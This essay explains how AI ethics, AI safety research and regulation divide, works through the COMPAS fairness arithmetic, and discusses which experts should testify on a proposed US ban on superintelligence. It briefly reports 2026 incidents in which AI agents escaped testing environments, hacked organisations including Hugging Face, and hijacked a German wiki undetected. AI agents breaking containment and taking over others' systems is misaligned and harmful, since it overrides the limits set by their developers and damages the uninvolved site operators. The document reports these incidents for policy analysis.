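# Expertise in AI ethics debates, and why public commentators disagree about AI risk

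## How AI ethics is divided between philosophy, technical research and regulation

AI ethics is the study of what is right, fair or legitimate in building and using artificial intelligence. Many people also use the term more narrowly, for the research community that works on fairness, accountability and the harms AI systems already cause. AI safety is a different research community, whose members try to keep advanced AI systems reliable and under human control. Much of their work concerns alignment, making an AI system pursue the aims or values people intend. Some of them entered the field because they worried about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. That worry is usually about superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

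Journalists and conference organisers tend to use "AI ethics" to describe the work of moral philosophers, engineers who test language models and lawyers who write compliance rules. These people may never have read one another's work.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (early 2026 version) separates AI ethics from AI policy, which it describes as mostly political, legal and technical, and from technical safety, which it describes as closely related but distinct. It gives several reasons for not treating the whole subject as a matter of risk: some moral considerations don't concern consequences, people still have to argue about how to value the consequences that matter, and some of the bad effects have already happened and so are no longer risks. The entry counts a problem as ethical only if the right thing to do is unclear. Fraud committed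 with a chatbot doesn't qualify, because everybody knows that fraud is wrong.

A researcher who audits hiring software for racial bias would probably reject that test, because the audit matters even if everyone agrees that the bias is wrong. So people disagree even about what counts as AI ethics, partly for historical reasons.

### Where the field came from

The oldest strand is computer ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer and Information Ethics* names Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, as the field's founder. Wiener helped develop electronic computers during the Second World War and expected them to bring a "second industrial revolution". In books published in 1948, 1950 and 1963, he wrote about unemployment, security, the responsibilities of computer professionals and machines that learn, but hardly anyone else took up this work at the time.

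The field got its name later from Walter Maner, who had not read Wiener. In 1976, while teaching medical ethics at Old Dominion University in Virginia, Maner noticed that his cases often became harder when they involved computers. He proposed a new branch of applied ethics for problems "aggravated, transformed or created by computer technology". His colleague Deborah Johnson agreed with "aggravated" and "transformed" but not "created". In her view, computers give old moral problems a new twist, and questions about databases are still questions about privacy. Their argument ran for decades and continues in the disagreement over whether AI demands a wholly new ethics, as Maner's position implies, or a good general ethicist can handle it, as Johnson's does.

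James Moor argued in 1985 that computers cause so much moral trouble because they keep creating new options for people. A computer can do anything that someone can describe as inputs, outputs and logical steps. Moor called the absence of rules for these new options a "policy vacuum". Often people also lack the concepts they need to write a rule, and have to work those out first.

Machine ethics developed in the early 2000s as the study of how to build machines that behave well themselves, whereas computer ethics is about what people should do with computers. Moor also contributed to this field, distinguishing between machines that merely have moral effects, machines that their designers have made safe by construction, and machines that reason explicitly about right and wrong. Alignment researchers have taken up much of this agenda, though many of them came from machine learning rather than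 philosophy.

The literature on superintelligence has separate origins. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Around the turn of the century, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted when this would happen. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which developed the idea into a sustained argument about its dangers.

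Research on fairness started from evidence that software already in use to score defendants, sort job applicants or analyse faces worked less well for some groups than for others. The field has had its own conferences since 2018, mainly FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society).

AI ethics is a young field. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates the first conference on the subject to 2012 and states that it probably still lacks an agreed scope, an agreed method and canonical works. As a result, no degree or licence identifies a qualified AI ethicist the way a medical licence identifies a qualified physician.

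### What the philosophers do

Philosophers produce arguments, distinctions and sometimes lists of principles. They publish in specialist journals such as *Minds and Machines* and *Philosophy & Technology*, in books, and increasingly in general philosophy journals whose editors used to ignore computing. More work on the subject has probably appeared since early 2020 than in all the years before. Most of these philosophers hold university posts, and a few work at AI companies.

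Four names come up constantly.

Luciano Floridi treats everything that exists as an informational object with at least minimal moral worth, so he considers needless damage to anything an evil. Outside philosophy he is better known for a list of AI principles he published with Josh Cowls in 2019. The list takes the four standard principles of medical ethics (do good, avoid harm, respect autonomy, be just) and adds a fifth for AI, that people must be able to understand the system and hold someone responsible for it.

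Shannon Vallor works in virtue ethics, which starts from character and the question of what sort of people we are becoming. Her central metaphor is AI as a mirror that reflects the recorded human past. She argues that a society that relies on AI may lose the practical wisdom it needs to do something new.

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argues that alignment is partly a moral problem that engineering cannot solve. Because people disagree deeply about values, he sees the task as finding fair principles for deciding which values a system should follow, which doesn't require discovering the one true morality first.

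Nick Bostrom's central idea, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so an intelligent system need not be good. He combines it with instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and survival. Together, they imply that a superintelligent system with a silly or harmless-sounding goal could still kill people who stood in its way.

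These four do not belong to a single school of thought. Floridi and Bostrom, for example, disagree about whether superintelligence deserves serious attention, so someone who has read only one of them will have a one-sided view of what philosophers think about AI.

### Technical research and its two camps

Technical research is divided between AI safety and AI ethics in the narrow sense. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) gives the clearest short account of the two traditions.

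*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper, gave safety research its modern shape by turning philosophers' fears into five engineering problems. A system may do damage on the way to its goal (negative side effects). It may find a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted (reward hacking). People may be unable to check its work often enough or well enough (scalable oversight). It may try something disastrous while learning (safe exploration). It may fail when conditions differ from its training data (distributional shift). Safety researchers develop training methods, tests designed to make a model misbehave, and tools for examining what happens inside it. They publish at major machine-learning conferences, in preprints and in AI company reports. Most are computer scientists. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, has strongly influenced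 which problems they study.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, is the camp's best-known academic. He proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and have to learn it from human behaviour, because that uncertainty gives a machine a reason to let people correct it or switch it off.

The narrow AI ethics camp draws on law, sociology, computer science and the study of science and technology. Its members audit deployed systems, document the data behind them, trace who bears the harms and recommend changes to institutions. They publish mainly at the FAccT and AIES conferences. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, showed with Joy Buolamwini that commercial face-analysis products made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. She attributes such failures to who builds the systems and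 whose data they use. Emily Bender, a linguist, argues that a language model learns only from the form of text and has no access to its meaning, so its fluency misleads people about what it understands. Kate Crawford describes AI as an extractive industry that depends on minerals, energy, badly paid labour and data taken from the public.

AI ethics researchers and AI safety researchers often share a concern under different names. Ethics researchers call for "transparency" and safety researchers for "interpretability", but both object that nobody can see why a model does what it does. When a system behaves badly, safety researchers suspect that its designers specified the objective wrongly, while ethics researchers suspect that it reproduces the inequalities of the society around it. Ethics researchers also say that talk of extinction distracts from present injustice, and safety researchers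 answer that engineers can rarely tell from calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" what to change in a model.

### How wide is the gap?

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the divide between AI safety and AI ethics research. They collected 102,329 papers from the 2020 to 2025 proceedings of twelve machine learning, language processing and specialist conferences. They searched these for 114 safety terms (such as "reward hacking", "red teaming" and "existential risk") and 102 ethics terms (such as "algorithmic bias", "surveillance technology" and "labor rights"), and kept every paper that matched at least one. They then used a language model to discard papers whose main topic was something else, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

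Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing the number of safety terms it matched by the number of all terms it matched. They classed papers that scored 1 as pure safety, papers that scored 0 as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. Of the papers, 44.6% were safety, 45.9% were ethics and only 9.5% were mixed. They labelled authors in the same way, using each author's combined papers, and mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. In that network, 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same camp.

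The 83.1% figure is less reliable than it looks, because authors are labelled by their papers and co-authors share at least one paper, which makes their labels more alike. Under the stated definitions, a pure-safety author and a pure-ethics author could never have written a paper together, since it would have to match only safety terms and also only ethics terms. The 16.9% of collaborations that cross between the two sides must therefore involve people with mixed records, presumably assigned to whichever side they lean towards. Of the authors in the network, 51.0% are mixed, 27.0% are pure safety and 22.0% are pure ethics. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks whose labels they had shuffled at random, and found it far outside what chance would produce. But shuffling also removes the similarity that sharing a paper creates, so the test does not show how much of the 83.1%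 results from people avoiding each other.

Their measure of distance suggests a milder separation. A chain of at most five co-authorships joins 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence), compared with 21.5% if the camp labels were assigned at random. But only 15.0% of pairs within the ethics camp are joined this way, so an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be linked to a random safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. At seven steps, the separation between the camps is no longer statistically significant.

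According to the paper's abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the camps. The results section gives a figure for authors instead, with the best-connected 5% lying on 88.1% of the shortest paths from one camp to the other. When the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, the figure is 86.4%. Almost all of the concentration therefore comes from a common feature of academic networks, that a few prolific people link everyone else, rather than from anything specific to safety and ethics.

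The dataset also has limits, some of which Roytburg and Miller acknowledge. Search terms sort papers by vocabulary, with "explainability" listed as a safety word and "transparency" as an ethics word, though a paper on either could belong to either camp. In a trial on papers they had labelled by hand, the safety list wrongly flagged 41.3% of unrelated papers and the ethics list 56%, so they added the language model as a second filter, which agreed closely with human annotators. Because the dataset is drawn from conference proceedings, it leaves out journals, books, preprints and company reports. It therefore includes very little work by philosophers and legal scholars, and largely misses a good deal of safety research.

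The 9.5% figure still holds. Very few papers use both vocabularies, so an organiser who invites a speaker from one camp probably won't hear the other camp's questions. However, the same data include 2,328 repeat authors who have used both vocabularies, so organisers have many such people to invite.

### From guidelines to law

AI regulation began with statements of ethical principles, many of them issued by companies, ministries and professional bodies in the second half of the 2010s. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 of these documents, 88% of them released after 2016, and coded their contents. Private companies had issued 19, government agencies 18, and academic and research institutions only nine. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for more than a third of the documents. African and South American countries were represented only through international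 organisations.

Eleven principles recurred across the 84 documents, and five appeared in more than half: transparency (73), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence, or avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). Sustainability appeared in 14 and solidarity in six.

The documents agree less than those counts suggest. The heading "justice and fairness" covers everything from non-discrimination to the right to challenge a decision. On transparency, some documents called for companies to disclose source code, others how they use data, and others a system's limitations. Jobin and colleagues also found that data-protection offices and non-profit groups mostly proposed audits, which let outsiders examine a system, whereas companies mostly proposed technical fixes. Commentators who say that "everyone agrees on fairness and transparency" are right that the documents share these terms,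 but the shared terms don't specify what a company must do.

Philosophers had a large part in this phase, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places at roughly 2015 to 2020. In the next phase, lawyers and officials wrote the statutes, with a few experts on technology and ethics taking part. They paid much less attention to philosophical work, though much of the activity was still called "AI ethics". In the European Union, for example, a High-Level Expert Group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines in 2019, and the group's make-up drew complaints. The legislation that grew out of that work, the EU AI Act, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sorts uses of AI by risk, bans a few, places heavy duties on "high-risk" ones and has separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots.

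The Act applies in stages. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which takes account of the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement against those providers; transparency rules |
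| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices |

The last two rows are the postponed ones. Legislators originally set the duties for high-risk uses for August 2026, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, marks a second postponement, from August 2027 to August 2028. The delays arose because companies need technical standards to know what compliance requires, and the two European standards bodies responsible, CEN and CENELEC, missed their August 2025 deadline. The European Commission argued that the high-risk rules could not work properly without the standards. The part of the Act closest to the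 concerns of fairness researchers was delayed because engineers on standards committees had not finished defining a fair or accurate system.

Since August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order a company to reduce a risk, and have a model withdrawn from the market. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's bulletin. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls technical talks with providers its "first tool of choice" and reserves the stronger powers for cases where talks are not enough. Many large developers had already signed a voluntary Code of Practice that spells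 out the duties. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among them.

The EU AI Act's first serious test came in the summer of 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments and hacked other organisations, including the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Act may not cover the incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the escapes might still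 count as failures of risk assessment, but some lawyers doubt it.

Loss of control over an AI agent is a textbook safety problem, but European officials also police the harms that concern the other camp. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation of the social network X over manipulated sexual images linked to its AI tool Grok, under the Digital Services Act rather than the AI Act. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), several bodies enforce the AI Act: the AI Office for general-purpose models, national authorities for most other systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor for the EU's own institutions. A speaker billed as an expert on "EU AI regulation" may know only one of these well.

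In the United States, by contrast, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on voluntary safety commitments on 29 September 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a self-regulatory framework, with a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls. It lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI as signatories, though later accounts list SpaceX in place of xAI. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A voluntary pact has no equivalent of the Commission's power to fine a company or pull a model from sale.

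The American plan does create work for another profession. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The companies have set January dates for reviews by their boards and for standards on internal controls, so the auditors are due before the standards they would audit against.

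## Dividing a question and choosing who should speak to it

People who organise panels on AI tend to pick a topic, such as "AI and justice" or "the dangers of superintelligence", and invite well-known people who have published on it. Because the parts of the field have so little contact, the guests may well come prepared for different discussions. A decision is a better starting point. Asking "Should the city stop using software to rank job applicants?" instead of naming the topic "AI in hiring" gives the panel something to settle and makes clear who has to act and what the options are.

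A decision of this kind usually involves technical, predictive, moral, legal and political questions. Technical questions are about what a system does now and how to check. Predictive questions are about what will happen under each option. Moral questions are about which outcomes matter most and what people owe each other. Legal questions are about what the law already requires and how a court would read a new rule. Political questions are about who gets to decide and what the public will accept.

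One way to tell technical, predictive and moral questions apart is to ask what would change a reasonable person's mind. A good test can settle a technical question now. A predictive question can't be settled until the date it asks about, so until then the best anyone can offer is a forecast, preferably from someone with a good record. Two people could agree about every fact and still disagree on a moral question.

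A single sentence often mixes several of these. In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders told reporters that if the leaders of AI companies acknowledge they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Engineers and security researchers can investigate whether the companies are losing control. Whether more advanced products would make things worse is a forecasting question. How much danger makes it irresponsible to carry on is a moral question, which skill in machine learning doesn't answer. Whether the government may stop a company is a question for lawyers first, and then for voters.

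The parts of a divided question still overlap somewhat, because anyone who measures whether a system is "safe" or "accurate" has already decided which failures count, and that decision is partly moral. So the people who answer the separate parts have to understand one another, and a distinction from the sociology of science helps here.

### Two levels of expertise

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguished contributory from interactional expertise in 2002. Contributory expertise is enough skill in a field to add to it, for instance by publishing in its specialist journals or designing one of its methods. Interactional expertise is enough knowledge of a field to talk and work usefully with its practitioners. A philosopher of biology, for example, may be unable to run an experiment but still help biologists with their work in conversation.

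Collins and Evans argued that people can have contributory expertise without a degree. One of their main examples came from Brian Wynne's research on sheep farmers in Cumbria, in the north of England, after fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl accident contaminated their hills. The farmers knew how their sheep grazed and how badly they did in pens, but the government scientists, who knew about radioactive caesium, mostly ignored the farmers. In Collins and Evans's terms, the farmers had contributory expertise about their own land and animals, and the scientists lacked the interactional expertise to use what the farmers knew.

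An organiser therefore needs each speaker to have contributory expertise in the part they will address and interactional expertise in the parts next to it. Without interactional expertise, the panellists give short lectures in turn instead of discussing the question with each other.

### Three kinds of AI ethics

In *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, the philosopher Emanuele Ratti divides the subject by how people relate ethics to AI. He calls the three kinds "ethics and AI", "ethics in AI" and "ethics of AI", and uses Collins and Evans's distinction to say what expertise each one needs.

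People who do "ethics and AI" can judge a system without examining its inner workings. They ask whether its outputs and purposes fit values that a society already holds, such as fairness or human rights. For example, they ask whether an opaque system undermines public trust, whether people have a right to an explanation of a decision about them, and who answers for a decision that nobody made by hand. They don't need to know how engineers trained a bank's mortgage software to show that it excludes applicants on unjust grounds. The lists of principles that Jobin and colleagues collected are also this kind of work. Ratti thinks it requires contributory expertise in law, moral and political philosophy, and political theory, but only a basic interactional grasp of AI.

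"Ethics in AI" is work on the design and development of AI systems. Its practitioners reason that if software leaks private data, its design allows the leak and somebody can change it. They ask which concept of privacy engineers can build into software, what to do when two definitions of fairness conflict mathematically, and how to fit ethical checks into a company's product pipeline. A typical product is differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics so that outsiders can hardly tell whether a particular person's record went into them. Ratti also puts research on aligning AI with human values in this group. The contributory expertise here is in AI and in organisation and management science, and the interactional expertise is in ethics and political philosophy. Management science matters because an engineer with a good privacy method still has to persuade colleagues to accept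 a constraint that could reduce profits.

"Ethics of AI" is the study of how a system and a human practice, such as medicine or teaching, change each other. A researcher might ask how AI changes the relationship between doctor and patient, or how writing with a chatbot affects students' intellectual skills. Ratti's example is a widely used health-care program that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019. It was supposed to predict which patients were at high risk, using spending on health care as a stand-in for illness. Spending is a reasonable measure for people who can get care, but many people can't because they lack insurance, a stable income or a nearby clinic, so they spend little however ill they are. The software rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients.

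That failure would have been hard to predict from the software or its purpose alone, because it arose from how the design interacted with differences in who gets to see a doctor. Ratti therefore wants contributory expertise in applied ethics, philosophy of technology and the social sciences, as well as a better interactional grasp of AI than a person needs to judge a system from outside.

Ratti concludes that no AI ethicist can reasonably claim to cover all three, so a speaker described only as an "AI ethics expert" should not be assumed to do so. But his scheme leaves out forecasting. None of his sample questions is about what AI systems will be able to do in five years, or how a rival country would respond to a ban. An organiser of a debate on superintelligence needs forecasters as well as the people Ratti lists.

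### Do critics of ethical principles aim at the wrong target?

Ratti also uses his classification to defend lists of ethical principles. Luke Munn, in *The uselessness of AI ethics* (2023), objected that such principles are too abstract to mean anything, remote from practice, and lack enforcement. Ratti replies that critics like Munn are judging "ethics and AI" by the aims of "ethics in AI". People weigh principles against each other, as they do the general provisions of a constitution, rather than following them as engineering rules. Particular communities then work out the detailed standards. His precedent is the Belmont Report, an American document of the late 1970s on research with human subjects. Its principles were broad enough for everyone to accept, including people who would later disagree about particular studies.

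He is right about one common complaint. An engineer can't work out from "AI should be fair" which measure of fairness to use, but nobody who wrote the principle promised it would settle that. The European Union's slow progress from broad guidelines to a statute and then to technical standards also gives his view some support.

Ratti mentions a separate complaint, that nobody suffers any consequences for ignoring the principles, but never answers it. This complaint is about enforcement and has nothing to do with engineering. Courts enforce constitutions, and when the Belmont Report appeared, American research institutions already had review boards that could block a study. A company that breaks its own voluntary AI principles may face neither a court nor a review board.

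Vagueness can also be a fault by the standards of "ethics and AI", because principles meant to orient a community have to rule something out. The guidelines that Jobin and colleagues read used "transparency" so loosely that a company could pick the least demanding meaning and declare itself transparent. A critic can point this out without asking philosophers to do an engineer's job. Ratti's defence works against people who want principles to serve as technical specifications, but it doesn't answer the rest of Munn's case.

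Ratti makes the same move in the other direction. Sina Fazelpour and David Danks had criticised ready-made fairness tools because engineers who use them adopt a moral concept without arguing for it. Ratti answers that making the argument is a job for "ethics and AI". That may be right, but a philosopher would then have to argue about the details on which the tools differ, and the basic grasp of AI that Ratti asks for may not be enough.

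### The COMPAS dispute in numbers

Courts in the United States use a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica, a news organisation, accused it of discriminating against Black defendants, and the company behind it, Northpointe (now Equivant), denied this. According to Ratti, the two sides were using different measures of fairness. Northpointe relied on calibration, which requires a given score to mean the same chance of reoffending for every group. ProPublica relied on predictive equality, which requires people who don't reoffend to have the same chance of being wrongly flagged as likely to reoffend, whatever their group.

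An invented example shows why these diverge. A tool assesses two groups of 1,000 defendants. In the first group, 50% will reoffend, and in the second, 30% will. For each group, the tool identifies 60% of the reoffenders, and 60% of its warnings are correct.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags | 300 | 180 |
| All warnings | 500 | 300 |
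| Wrong warnings | 200 | 120 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Share of them wrongly flagged | 40% | about 17% |

In the first group, the 300 correct warnings are 60% of all warnings, so there are 500 warnings and 200 of them are wrong. That means 40% of the 500 people who don't reoffend are wrongly flagged. In the second group, the 180 correct warnings are also 60% of the total, so there are 300 warnings and 120 are wrong, but 700 people in this group don't reoffend, so only about 17% of them are wrongly flagged.

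The same steps work for any numbers. Let r be the share of a group who reoffend, c the share of reoffenders the tool catches, and p the share of its warnings that are right. Then:

share wrongly flagged = c × (1 − p)/p × r/(1 − r)

With c and p both at 60%, the first two factors multiply to 0.4. Only the odds of reoffending, r/(1 − r), differ between the groups, at 1 in the first and 3/7 in the second. If c and p are equal across the groups and the reoffending rates differ, tuning cannot close the gap unless the tool never gives a wrong warning or catches nobody.

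Lowering the first group's rate from 40% to 17% while keeping 60% of warnings right would mean catching only about 129 of the 500 reoffenders instead of 300. To still catch 300, about 78% of the tool's warnings in that group would have to be right. That would require a more accurate tool, and a warning would then indicate a different chance of reoffending in each group.

Full calibration requires low scores, as well as warnings, to be equally reliable for both groups. In the example they aren't, since 40% of the people the tool clears in the first group reoffend, compared with about 17% in the second. Researchers have proved similar impossibility theorems for calibrated risk scores, so the conflict doesn't depend on considering only the warnings.

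The mathematics shows, then, that ProPublica and Northpointe could both have been right about their figures, and that no programmer could have satisfied everyone. It doesn't show which measure should take priority. One argument for Northpointe's choice is that a judge ought to be able to read a warning the same way for every defendant. Another is that the gap in wrong warnings arises even when the tool treats people with the same score alike. The argument against it is that people who would never have reoffended are more than twice as likely to get a wrong warning if they belong to the first group. If poverty or unequal treatment raised that group's rate, the tool also adds to a disadvantage the group already had.

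Which mistakes matter most also depends on what a warning leads to. A wrong warning that leads to jail may take away months of somebody's freedom. If the warning leads instead to a place on a job-training scheme, hardly anyone would mind a wrong one, and the people with a complaint would be those the tool missed.

The 50% and 30% might also be wrong, because court data usually record arrests or convictions and not every offence. A panel on COMPAS could use a criminologist for that factual question and a statistician for the table. The philosopher should be able to follow the table.

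### A ban on AI that builds better AI

Predictive questions matter far more in the next case. Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the work of building better AI, so that each advance helps produce the next. In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules.

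The bill would also outlaw any system with a "precursor" trait, meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece against the bill, reports that the first of six such traits is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. In November Casar called for a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement.

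Other members of Congress want milder measures. *Civilizational extinction risk* (Stan, 2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill to keep self-improving models illegal until safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity. Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan propose only monitoring AI research done by AI systems. Under their proposal, a federal centre would track how well the systems do this research and could ask companies how much of it nobody reviews (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*).

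A committee would state the decision better by asking "Should Congress now ban recursive self-improvement, allow it only under licence, or monitor it?" than by asking "Are you for or against the ban?" The first question breaks up roughly as follows.

| Sub-question | Kind |
|---|---|
| How much AI research do AI systems already do without people? | Technical |
| Could a test tell forbidden self-improvement from ordinary help with code? | Technical |
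| When might AI run the whole research process, and would people keep control of it? | Predictive |
| Would developers in China carry on regardless? | Predictive, political |
| How much risk of disaster may anyone impose on others for the sake of the benefits? | Moral |
| What exactly would a company have to do to break the law? | Legal |
| Who should have the last word: Congress, a new department or the companies? | Political |

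Recent Senate line-ups have been lopsided. For a private briefing on 16 September, Sanders chose Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and the independent researcher Ajeya Cotra. Nobody from the big AI companies was due to speak. In 2023, the Senate brought technology executives into its AI Insight Forums and asked them what rules they could accept. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* makes this comparison and notes that the choice of witnesses shapes the questions that follow. The sub-questions above suggest a different panel of six.

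**An engineer who automates research at an AI company** can say how much of that work still needs a person, and whether a test could separate systems that have the first precursor trait from those that don't. The bill's sponsors said in September that today's models can already "automate research to build smarter AI". If that is accurate, the trait covers systems now in use, which is Reason's main objection. An engineer is also a better choice than a chief executive, and perhaps easier to get. The chairman of the 30 September Senate hearing on rogue AI agents said that OpenAI's Sam Altman had declined to appear (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

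One witness should be a specialist in measuring and forecasting AI progress, because building AI doesn't by itself teach anyone to predict its effects. *More likely than not that humanity loses control* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta could not quantify the worst-case risk at a New York City hearing in October. In November, the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because AI was contributing to the research. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2026), who used to do forecasting at OpenAI, gave a personal guess of about 50% for the chance that companies automate the whole research process by the end of 2028. This witness should explain how far METR's estimate supports a guess like Kokotajlo's.

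**A lawyer who knows how courts read criminal and regulatory statutes** should speak to the bill's wording. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), sets out penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for firms. Penalties this severe make the wording important, yet the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it. If a company let a model write most of its code, the engineer could describe the practice, but a prosecutor would have to show that it fits the words "greatly accelerate".

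**A moral or political philosopher who works on risk.** Casar hopes that AI will bring medical breakthroughs, and a pause might delay some of them. The committee has to consider how to weigh a delayed cure against a small or disputed chance of catastrophe, and whether a few companies may take that chance on behalf of people who never agreed to it. The philosopher's job is to show the members which answers are consistent and what each would commit them to, so that they can decide how to vote.

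According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Their objection depends on what Beijing wants and whether inspectors could detect a secret training project. An AI engineer is unlikely to know either, so an expert on China's AI policy and on checking compliance with treaties should speak to it.

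**On loss of control, the speaker could be somebody who runs a website that escaped AI agents took over.** This choice is less obvious than the others, since a catastrophe would affect everyone, but some people have already been harmed by a loss of control without being consulted. In 2026, agents from OpenAI hijacked a German wiki for two months. No monitoring system caught it, and two outside researchers found out by searching the internet. Like the Cumbrian farmers, the people who run such a site may know things that the specialists don't, such as what the intrusion looked like from their side and how long the company took to answer them.

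An affected witness also has a claim to be heard that doesn't depend on expertise, because lawmakers should answer to the people who bear the harm. But a wiki administrator can't speak for patients who would lose from a pause, so the committee should take written evidence from those patients. One bad experience also doesn't show how common such incidents are, and the forecaster should say so if the story starts to dominate the hearing.

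The list includes no witness for the last sub-question, about who should have the final word. Witnesses can describe how each arrangement would work, but the choice belongs to legislators, whom voters can remove.

### How a panel goes wrong

Suppose the committee fills all six seats with AI researchers. They may well agree on how much research AI systems now do. Then a senator asks whether a 5% chance of disaster is acceptable, and one researcher calls it monstrous while another calls it justified by the benefits. Both sound equally expert, so the audience concludes that the science is divided, when the witnesses have only shown that their values differ.

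The bill comes close to this mistake. Its proposed department would have an advisory board of AI experts to give "independent scientific and technical advice", in the words of the summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. But the department would also have to decide which models are safe enough to release, and "safe enough" is partly a moral judgement. The summary mentions no lawyers, ethicists or affected people on the board. The problem is less serious because the board would only advise, and the officials who decide would answer to the president and Congress. But those officials would still get expert help with only the technical part of the question.

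A well-mixed panel can also fail if its speakers answer different sub-questions and mistake this for disagreement. In the week that Sanders unveiled his bill, he said that companies were losing control of their systems, while President Trump said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was well ahead of China. Both could be right, because companies might be losing control of a technology that would also give the first country to master it an enormous advantage. The two men also used "superintelligence" differently. Sanders's bill defines it as AI that rivals or surpasses people across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. Trump had announced that he would use the word for AI in general, because "artificial" makes it "sound fake".

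A moderator can fix this on the spot by asking each speaker the other's question. Sanders would have to say whether he'd keep the ban if China refused to join it. His bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, but that doesn't answer the question. Trump would have to say what a country has won if it builds the system first but can't control it.

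## Which branches of philosophy the debate needs

The Senate panel in the last example had one seat for a philosopher who works on risk. But philosophers specialise as narrowly as engineers do, and an expert on consciousness may know little about elections or insurance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers of mind and moral philosophers took up AI first, followed by political philosophers, philosophers of science and those in several other fields. An organiser who knows what each branch studies can pick the right philosopher and notice when an engineer or a minister makes a philosophical claim in passing.

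### Normative ethics

Normative ethics is the study of what makes an act right or wrong. Debaters need it when they agree on what an AI system will probably do but still have to decide whether to release it. The usual method is to take one case, change a detail and see whether the verdict changes.

Suppose a company has built a medical chatbot that will help millions of people. Each year it will save 2,000 lives by spotting illnesses early and cause 50 deaths through rare bad advice. With six more months of work, the engineers could prevent those 50 deaths.

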